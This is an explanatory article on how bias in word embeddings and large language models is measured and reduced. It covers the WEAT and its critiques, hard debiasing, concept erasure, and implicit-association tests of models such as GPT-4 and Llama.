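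That would be enormous by the psychologists' convention, but the WEAT effect size is on a different scale. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the Science paper, that it can't exceed 2. It also doesn't depend on how large the differences are. If the rose scored 0.02 and the wasp −0.02, the effect would still be 1.41, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the difference between the scores. A high value means that the two sets separate cleanly, though the distance between them may be tiny.

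WEAT uses a permutation test to check whether a difference could be luck. The test reshuffles the target words into two new sets of equal size and counts how often these sets differ by more than the real ones. The four words above allow six splits, and none has a larger difference than the real one. The published formula counts only larger differences, so it gives a p-value of zero here, even though two of the six splits, including the real one, tie for the largest difference. Long lists don't have this problem, because 25 flowers and 25 insects allow about 126 trillion splits.

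### Ten tests on web text

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe, an existing embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. They checked their results by repeating the analysis with a word2vec embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they had little room to pick words that would give the result they wanted.

| Comparison | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
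|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments or weapons with pleasant words | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American or African American names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Names from a résumé experiment with pleasant words | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same names, shorter list of pleasant words | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male or female names with career words | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
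| Mathematics or arts with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science or arts with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental or physical disease with "temporary" words | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All eight IAT results reappeared with GloVe. With word2vec, the effect for racial names dropped by more than half, and the effect for young and old people's names vanished. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to word2vec's smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare.

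Caliskan and colleagues warn against reading across the rows to conclude that the web is more prejudiced than people. The IAT's standard deviation comes from reaction times and WEAT's from differences between words, so 1.50 and 1.35 are not on the same scale. Both columns do show the association in the same direction.

The résumé names come from an experiment in which employers invited applicants with European American names to interview 50% more often than otherwise identical applicants with African American names. Caliskan and colleagues count the effect size of 1.50 as further evidence that implicit associations help to explain such decisions. That inference seems too strong, because the result shows that web text links the African American names with less pleasant words but can't show what the employers had in mind.

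### What the IAT measures in people

Psychologists disagree about what an IAT score measures. It may reflect an attitude that the person hides or doesn't notice, or familiarity with associations common in the culture, whether or not the person agrees with them. The match with embeddings fits the second reading rather well, since web text comes from millions of writers. Caliskan and colleagues think their results add to the credibility of the IAT. The results do make it harder to dismiss IAT scores as a quirk of pressing keys, but they don't show that someone with a high score will treat others badly. The team's draft cites a 2016 laboratory study in which IAT scores did not predict how well participants cooperated.

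Other researchers have compared embeddings with the IAT in more detail. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes work by Kurdi and colleagues on how 600 billion words of online text portray 20 social groups, such as Muslims and the unemployed. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that the groups people see as warm will not tend to be the ones they see as competent. But in both the embeddings and the IAT scores, groups associated with warmth also tended to be associated with competence. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes implicit bias with explicit bias. This is plausible, because people also write down opinions they hold openly, and an embedding cannot separate these from implicit bias.

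### Word lists, word frequency and chance

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls WEAT "arguably the most popular benchmark" for bias in word embeddings. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that it systematically overestimates bias. One reason is word frequency. In embeddings like GloVe and word2vec, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how strongly the words go together in the training text, while a vector's length depends on how common the word is. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 5, and its dot product with each of two attribute vectors, of lengths 3 and 2, is 6. The cosines are then 6/15 = 0.4 and 6/10 = 0.6, so WEAT scores the neutral word as leaning toward the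 second attribute.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this often does little harm in tests of gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. The pleasant and unpleasant words used in the tests on racial names may not be.

They also show that the choice of words can decide the result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero. This example is a little unfair to Caliskan and colleagues, whose lists had at least six words each. With one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or −2, and the permutation test compares only two splits, so its p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The example is still a good reason to distrust any WEAT result from a handful of words that the researcher chose.

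Large effects are also more likely to arise by chance when the word lists are short. In the test on mathematics and the arts, with eight words in each set, an effect of 1.06 had a p-value of 0.018. With lists of that length, an effect of 0.8, which psychologists would call large, would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, think that even these p-values overstate how certain the results are. WEAT averages each target word's similarities to all the attribute words and treats the average as one data point. Two words can have the same average even if one word's similarities are nearly equal and the other's vary widely, and the test does not use that difference. To illustrate, they generated random distances with no bias and picked out an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27.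 In the raw data, the average gap between the groups in their distance to one attribute set was somewhere between 0.005 and 0.061, and there was no clear gap for the other set.

Their alternative is a model that estimates the distance for each protected word separately, along with the uncertainty, and compares stereotyped attributes with control words, which earlier studies had mostly left out. For "muslim", attributes from the matching stereotype tended to be closest, but attributes from stereotypes about other religions were also closer than the neutral words. For "priest", ordinary words about people were closest. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the short lists in common use usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. They tested lists for religion, gender and race from a later study, so their findings don't directly overturn the ten results in the table, but they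 do suggest that those tests should be repeated with longer lists and control words.

### Tracing an association to particular articles

If an embedding learns its associations from text, it should be possible to identify which texts they came from. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tried this with 20 years of New York Times articles. Deleting each article in turn and retraining the embedding to see how the WEAT score changes would take far too long for a whole newspaper archive. Random variation between training runs would also hide the effect of any single article.

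Brunet and colleagues found a way to estimate, without retraining, how removing an article would change a GloVe embedding's WEAT score. GloVe learns from a table that records how often each pair of words occurs close together, and every article adds its own counts to that table. The researchers subtracted one article's counts, used a mathematical approximation to estimate how the vectors of the WEAT words would move, and recalculated the score. To check the estimates, they removed whole groups of articles, retrained, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The two agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985).

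The test measured how strongly the embeddings associated science with men and the arts with women, and the effect size for the full archive was 1.14. Most articles had little effect on this result, but removing the 1,000 that contributed most, about 0.07% of the archive, reversed the association. Removing random articles almost never made a significant difference. The list of influential articles mostly makes sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association, as did a piece headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", nearly all of whom were men. An article on the pay gap for women in astronomy weakened it.

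Part of the reversal comes from a weakness in WEAT, so it doesn't establish that a newspaper's bias sits in a few hundred articles that an editor could remove. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector depends on few passages, so a few deletions can move it a long way, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. This weakness probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because removing the 10,000 most influential articles (under 1% of the archive) also cut the effect in a separate word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11 and shifted the science and arts words on a different measure of gender bias.

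### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) developed a different measure in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, working at the same time as Caliskan's team and mostly with the Google News embedding. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector that points from male usage toward female usage, and subtracting "man" from "woman" does roughly the same. The differences for ten such pairs are not parallel, since "man" also means humanity and can be a verb. They therefore calculated the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences, and called it the gender direction.

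Word embeddings pick up associations that counting phrases would miss. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual, so counting these phrases would suggest that nursing is a male job. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to the female words, presumably because of all the other words around it.

In the Google News embedding, the occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten American crowdworkers to judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these judgements and the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers call this strong, though "moderate" might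 be fairer. The order of occupations correlated much more closely, at 0.81, with the order in a GloVe embedding of web text, so the order doesn't depend on one training method or one body of text.

Gender can also affect the similarity between two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that the gender direction accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

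For the embedding as a whole, they averaged the size of the cosine between the gender direction and each of 327 occupation words, ignoring whether it pointed toward men or women. They took the result, 0.08, as confirmation that many occupation words lean toward one gender. But the number is hard to interpret on its own, since vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different dimensions on the same Wikipedia articles and found that the score fell toward zero as the number of dimensions grew. The number of dimensions could also determine whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased. The ranking of occupations by how far they leaned was fairly stable once the vectors had at least 128 dimensions, so it is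 safer to trust than a single score for the whole embedding.

### Analogies and the word that could not come back

Bolukbasi's paper is famous for the analogy in its title. To complete "man is to king as woman is to…", a program calculates king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, "queen". With "computer programmer" in place of "king", the program returned "homemaker".

The paper also searched for analogies more systematically. A program looked for pairs of words that were fairly close in meaning and whose difference pointed the same way as the difference between "she" and "he". Ten crowdworkers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five of them found a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, about a fifth of the total, including sewing and carpentry, and nurse and surgeon. At least five considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king.

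In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the standard programs for solving analogies are not allowed to return any of the words in the question. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", this excludes "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction, the answer was "doctor", and the answer to the famous "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

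When the program is allowed to return its input words, it mostly does ("man is to king as woman is to king"), and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. A method that does this would return "doctor" for "doctor" however biased the vectors were, so that answer doesn't prove that the embedding is unbiased. Analogies of this kind are poor evidence for or against bias.

The systematic search also involves arbitrary choices. It can't pair a word with itself, and it used only the 50,000 most frequent words. With Bolukbasi's settings, the method completes "man is to doctor as woman is to…" with "midwife". A larger vocabulary gives "gynecologist", which was narrowly excluded at rank 51,839. A stricter limit on how far apart the two words may be gives "doctors".

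Nissim and colleagues also found that researchers see what they expect. The first version of a 2019 paper reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The paper's team had accidentally typed the question the wrong way round, and the program had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through a list of top answers until they found a biased one. Nissim and colleagues still believe that embeddings encode human biases, and the crowd ratings of occupations and the WEAT results don't depend on analogies.

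### A century of text

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of measurement to study history. They measured whether occupation words were closer to words for women or words for men in nine embeddings, each trained on American text from one decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. They compared the results with census records of who did those jobs.

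In every decade, the words for occupations with more women were closer to the words for women. The relation was also stable, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12% female in text from any decade. On average, occupation words were closer to the words for men throughout, but the gap shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs rose.

No census records which adjectives people associate with each gender, so Garg and colleagues used two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated 230 adjectives as typical of men or women. The embeddings of the 1970s and 1990s matched those ratings much more closely than chance would predict. In the 1910 embeddings, the adjectives most strongly associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 they were "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial". The associations changed most sharply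 in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

WEAT also allows comparisons between languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* used translated IAT word lists to test Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found the pattern its title describes. The objection about word frequency is stronger here than in English, because the translated words for men and women may not be equally common in every language.

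### Is an accurate association a bias?

Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly GloVe associated 50 occupation words with female words, and compared this with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census data was 0.84. They call such associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts. One could say that an embedding like this is accurate rather than prejudiced.

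A correlation of 0.90 is weaker support for that than it sounds, because it would be just as high if the embedding exaggerated every gap threefold. It shows only that the occupations line up in nearly the same way in both sets of numbers. Garg and colleagues also tested whether the associations follow the facts or people's beliefs about them more closely. They put women's actual share of each job and Bolukbasi's crowd ratings into one statistical model. The ratings still helped to explain the associations in Google News, but the actual shares added nothing significant. This suggests that the embedding had learned the stereotype more than the actual makeup of the workforce. The test isn't decisive, because the shares were from 2015 and the news articles were older, which makes the shares look less informative than they are.

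Text does not represent the world accurately. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak observe that people write about heads far more than about kidneys, although people have more kidneys than heads. Training can add further distortion. Using a measure designed to avoid WEAT's faults, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec left most words about as gendered as they were in the training text, but made stereotyped words such as "nurse" more gendered.

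A historian would want to keep an association that matched the workforce exactly, but the same association can still do harm in a program that makes choices. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate rendered two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." If 65% of doctors were men, "he" would be the best single guess, but a program that guessed "he" every time would present all doctors as men.

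Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of someone searching for a computer science student at a university, where two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. An embedding that places "computer programmer" closer to male names could cause John's page to rank above Mary's. Both are already computer science students, so the searcher learns nothing more about either of them from the share of women among programmers. In this case the association is a bias in the moral sense, even if it matches employment statistics.

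A real search engine might not behave this way. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT was first used to show that human associations appear in text, and that researchers only later used it to predict bias. The paper found that scores of this kind did not correlate with bias in the programs that use the embeddings.

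## Trying to remove bias from word embeddings

### Choosing which words should be neutral

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender bias to remove it. Their method, hard debiasing, edits the finished vectors without retraining the embedding. It starts from the gender direction, which they had calculated from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he".

Someone then has to decide which words should lose their gender, such as "nurse", and which should keep it, such as "queen". The team used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from about 26,000 common ones. They trained a classifier on that list to find more among the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News embedding. This brought the total to 6,449, and they treated everything else as neutral. They admit that the choice is subjective and should depend on what the embedding is for.

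### Subtracting the gender direction

The first step, neutralising, subtracts each neutral word's component along the gender direction g and rescales what is left to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

In a made-up embedding with three numbers per word, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The dot product of "nurse" and g is 0.6, so the program subtracts (0.6, 0, 0) from "nurse" and gets (0, 0.64, 0.48). It then divides by the length of this vector, 0.8, to get (0, 0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to g.

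A neutral word can still be closer to one half of a pair than to the other, because paired words differ in more than gender. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The second step, equalising, fixes this by making the two words in a pair identical apart from gender. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, "grandmother" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and "babysit", already neutralised, is (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" has a cosine of 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". The average of the pair is (0.1, 0.3, 0.4), or (0, 0.3, 0.4) without its gender component. Both words keep this shared part and get gender components of equal size and opposite sign, chosen to give each vector a length of 1. "Grandmother" becomes about (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) and "grandfather" about (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4), and "babysit" now has a cosine of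 0.3 with both.

Equalising also erases differences that a program may need. For example, "grandfather" can also mean to exempt existing cases from a rule, but "grandmother" is not used this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore proposed a softer version that changes the vectors less, but it removed less of the bias.

Hard debiasing reduced the stereotypes in analogies that match "she" and "he". Crowdworkers rated 19% of the top 150 pairs as stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it, and the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The edit hardly affected the embedding's usefulness. Scores on two benchmarks that check whether related words have similar vectors went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a benchmark of analogies stayed at 57.0.

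The method more or less guarantees the fall from 19% to 6%, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. The search looks for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". After equalising, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction, and two neutralised words can't differ along it. A pair like "nurse" and "surgeon" therefore scores zero, whatever else the vectors contain.

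Bolukbasi and colleagues called gender's effect on the similarity between neutral words "indirect bias". They checked whether debiasing reduced it in one case, the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football". "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five after debiasing, but "bookkeeper" stayed. They didn't measure indirect bias more widely because, they said, they had no ground truth to compare with.

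### Words that kept their neighbours

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender bias remains in word embeddings after debiasing. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and selected the 500 most female and 500 most male of the rest, based on their vectors before debiasing. A standard algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original female and male groups 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% expected by chance.

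In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and asked it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time on the debiased vectors and 98.3% on the original ones.

The invented embedding helps to explain these results. Here are three more words, with their similarity to "nurse" before and after neutralising:

| Word | Original vector | Cosine with "nurse" before | Cosine with "nurse" after |
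|---|---|---|---|
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| caregiver | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | −0.18 | 0.28 |

None of these words leans toward "she" or "he" any more, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and "caregiver" and far from "captain". Anyone who knows that receptionists and caregivers are stereotypically women can infer the stereotype about nurses from where the word sits. In the Google News embedding, the subtraction changes even less. The average occupation word had a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction, and a word with that cosine loses less than 1% of its squared length, which is why the benchmark scores barely changed and the words' neighbours stayed the same.

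Gonen and Goldberg measured this as the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. Its correlation with the word's original bias was 0.74 before debiasing and 0.69 after. They also tested a method that trains a new embedding and pushes gender into the last number of each vector, so that users can delete that number. The classifier still recovered the original gender of 96.5% of the held-out words.

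These percentages don't measure how much prejudice is left, though. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program can separate many of them by distinguishing sport from clothes and motherhood, and no sensible edit would prevent that. But Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program could learn from biased hiring records to favour men, and it could use differences in topic just as well as stereotypes. The words would act as proxies for gender, as postcodes do for race after a developer deletes race from the data.

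Debiasing can make gender easier to detect. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) looked at short biographies and averaged the gender component of all the words in each one. With ordinary GloVe vectors, this average was only a weak clue to the person's gender (−0.166 for men and −0.138 for women). With debiased vectors, a classifier could identify the gender easily, probably because neutralised words add nothing to the average, so words such as "she" and "his" stand out more.

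Reducing bias during training may give better results. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained an embedding against an adversary, a second model trained to predict each word's gender component from its vector. Clustering then matched the original gender 66% of the time, compared with 88.9% after hard debiasing of the same embedding. The training text was a single book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 distinct words. Kenna did not report whether the vectors were still useful, and scrambling them would also have lowered the score.

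### Do embedding scores predict unfair behaviour?

All these tests measure the vectors, but only the programs that use the vectors affect people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues asked whether a lower WEAT score makes those programs fairer. They used two methods that move words relative to each other, rather than hard debiasing, which leaves the neighbours in place. One method removes stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text. The other adjusts the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and toward "analyst". The team could also reverse both methods to make embeddings more biased.

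They built hundreds of models this way, using two embedding methods (word2vec and fastText), and tested them on two tasks. The first was to work out whom a pronoun refers to in English, and the researchers compared errors on sentences that fit job stereotypes with errors on sentences that don't. The second was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and they compared errors on tweets about different groups.

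WEAT did not correlate consistently with unfair behaviour across these conditions. The pronoun task came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments it shares with other words. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in how much hate speech the program caught when the bias was changed one way, and negatively when it was changed the other way. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition.

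Even the choice of embedding method could reverse an unfairness. Before any change to the bias, the English detector's flags were correct 10 percentage points more often for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women when it used fastText, but 4 points less often when it used word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished program.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two kinds of test mostly measured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, while the pronoun task concerns physicians and secretaries. They took new word lists from the pronoun task, with stereotypically male and female jobs on one side and "he", "him", "she" and "her" on the other, and made 45 embeddings with different amounts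 of bias. With these lists, WEAT had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 with bias in the pronoun task, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the old lists. A second embedding measure, which trains a small classifier on one set of words and applies it to another, reached 0.56 to 0.67.

Matching the lists did not help with hate speech, where the correlations for WEAT stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task resembles WEAT because both involve linking one word with another. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to use more than single words.

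Katô and Miyao's reply shows that the 2021 study was too pessimistic about one task, but it doesn't show that WEAT works as a general predictor. They also used expanded versions of the new lists to change the bias of the embeddings. This meant moving "physician" relative to "she" and then testing a program on sentences about physicians and "she", so an effect was to be expected. Even when an embedding had a WEAT score of zero, the program's accuracy score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences.

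The dispute has moved to large language models, which have replaced static embeddings as the leading way to process language. Static embeddings give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, while large language models compute a new vector for each word from the text around it. The evidence on whether these models' internal associations affect decisions is also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes studies that found weak correlations between bias in a model's associations and bias in its decisions when developers trained the model further for one task, and others that found stronger correlations when they adapted it with prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that some of the conflict may come from measuring the two kinds of bias differently. Using one measure for both, it found that biases in a model can carry over to the tasks people give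 it.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, and others are still developing ways to edit internal vectors, but a large association need not affect decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the models guessed a person's status from the surname alone, seven of the eight rated elite names significantly higher than common ones, by as much as 62 points out of 100. The models then scored candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who were identical except for their surnames. An elite surname had a negligible effect in five models. Only one of the other three clearly favoured elite names, and the effect was small.

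The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether the two are related. The individual models are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but almost no effect on decisions, so at least in these tasks, a model can have a stereotyped association that barely affects its decisions.

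### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure means editing a model's vectors so that other programs can't read a trait from them. Hard debiasing was an early form of it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) went further by training a linear classifier to find the direction to remove. The classifier predicts gender from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. They removed the direction it relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated the process because several directions can each carry some information about gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection gave about as much protection as 35 rounds of this process, with less damage to the rest of the embedding.

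Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling two groups apart if and only if both groups have the same average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

Researchers tested erasing gender from vectors of biographies produced by BERT, an older language model that takes context into account. A classifier used the vectors to predict each person's profession. To measure unfairness, the researchers compared the share of women in each profession whom the classifier labelled correctly with the share of men, and combined these gaps across professions. Erasing gender cut the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

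That may seem odd, since no linear classifier could detect gender in those vectors. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a result that helps to explain it. Suppose 40% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% of the men. Suppose also that the vectors reveal nothing about gender once the profession is known, so that nurses of both sexes have the same average vector m₁, and everyone else has the average m₀. Then

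women's average − men's average = (0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀) − (0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀) = 0.3(m₁ − m₀)

Erasure has to bring this difference to zero. Making m₁ equal to m₀ would do that, but then a linear classifier couldn't tell nurses from other people. The only alternative is to let male and female nurses have different averages, which makes gender detectable among nurses. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women within each profession, so equal averages over the whole population may not close it. This trade-off resembles the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates when base rates differ.

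He and colleagues tested the idea on images, so they have no direct evidence about text, but the algebra applies to any vectors. They propose erasing a trait separately within each task group. This works only if whoever erases the trait knows the task in advance, and the publisher of a general-purpose embedding does not.

Linear methods are also limited because a more flexible classifier can often recover information that a linear one can't. Saillenfest and Lemberger try to match the whole distribution of vectors across groups, not only the average. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild it from the compressed version and the person's gender. Since the second network receives gender separately, the first can drop it and keep everything else. On the BERT biographies, classifiers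 then predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, accuracy for profession was about 61% at the same level of erasure.

The theory behind this method assumes that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping. This assumption fails for biographies because some professions employ far more women than others. Simai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

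### When hiding a bias is enough

Hiding a bias without removing it may be enough, depending on how the edited vectors are used. If a program only compares words with "he" and "she", hard debiasing removes all the gender bias it could pick up. Editing the vectors also helps, though less, when a classifier isn't refitted to them. In the biographies, erasing gender reduced the gap by 58% when the profession classifier was left unchanged, but by only 20% when it was refitted.

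Most developers train a new program on the vectors, and training picks up whatever helps the program reproduce its labels. If those labels came from biased decisions, any clues about gender left in the vectors will help, and experiments so far have nearly always found some. Showing that a bias has been removed therefore requires retraining the program on the edited vectors and comparing how it treats equally qualified men and women, even if the embedding itself has a low bias score.

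## Testing the associations of large language models

Researchers can look for prejudice in a large language model by asking it questions, without access to its vectors. Often they have no other option, because companies keep the inner workings of their commercial models private. But direct questions reveal little about a model trained to avoid prejudiced statements. Developers usually do this training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

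In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for bias using existing tests and found almost none. When a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time. An earlier study had found that it rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Psychologists had already seen people support equality in questionnaires but behave differently elsewhere, and had developed indirect tests such as the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in response. Bai and colleagues developed indirect tests for language models.

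### Julia or Ben

Their LLM Word Association Test uses the IAT's word lists but doesn't time anything. The researchers give the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about family and half about careers. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

score = (share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

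If Julia gets 8 of 10 family words and Ben gets 7 of 10 career words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and a perfectly reversed one −1. A model that gives every word to Ben scores 0. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, but the paper's own worked example divides as above. Here the printed formula would give 0.505.)

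A single answer is weak evidence of bias, because with seven words of each kind, a model that assigned each word by coin flip would typically score about 0.27 away from zero. Bai and colleagues therefore used 33,600 prompts, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They tested two models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four open ones based on Meta's Llama. In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five of seven arts subjects and "boy" five of seven sciences, for a score of 0.43. In another, it gave "white" all eight pleasant words and "black" all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. They found a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the one for sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to score higher than small ones.

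The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "white", which are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this ambiguity in Llama 3 70B by comparing the base model with the version Meta trained to behave well. The training cut the share of prejudiced answers to direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. In word pairing, where an even split would be 50%, it raised the share of answers linking "black" with bad things from 64.1% to 91.4%. But when the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the stereotyped choice 38.5% of the time, leaning slightly against the stereotype.

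Sun and colleagues then looked inside a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the trained version represented "black" and "white" in these prompts more as colours than as races. When they inserted the internal state that the words produce in a sentence about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that the model's training to avoid racism isn't applied to these prompts because the model doesn't adequately represent the words' racial meaning. Some of the pairings may also have nothing to do with race, since English has long used black for grief and white for innocence. That would explain the pairing of "black" with "tragic" better than its pairing with "revolver".

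### From word pairs to decisions

Bai and colleagues built a companion test, the LLM Relative Decision Test, to find out whether models with stereotyped associations make stereotyped decisions. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each one of two roles. For example, it describes Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. When given a Black and a White job candidate, it more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's.

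The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions, though they never refused a word test. When they did decide, they chose against the marginalised group more often than chance would predict, and the paper's test statistic implies a rate of about 61%. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which applied the same method to clinical decisions, reported a rate of 66.4%.

The bias seems to depend heavily on comparing two people. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its answer was yes for a female student studying science in 91% of cases and for one studying humanities in every case. The answers were still not perfectly even-handed, but a student who asked only about herself would rarely have noticed.

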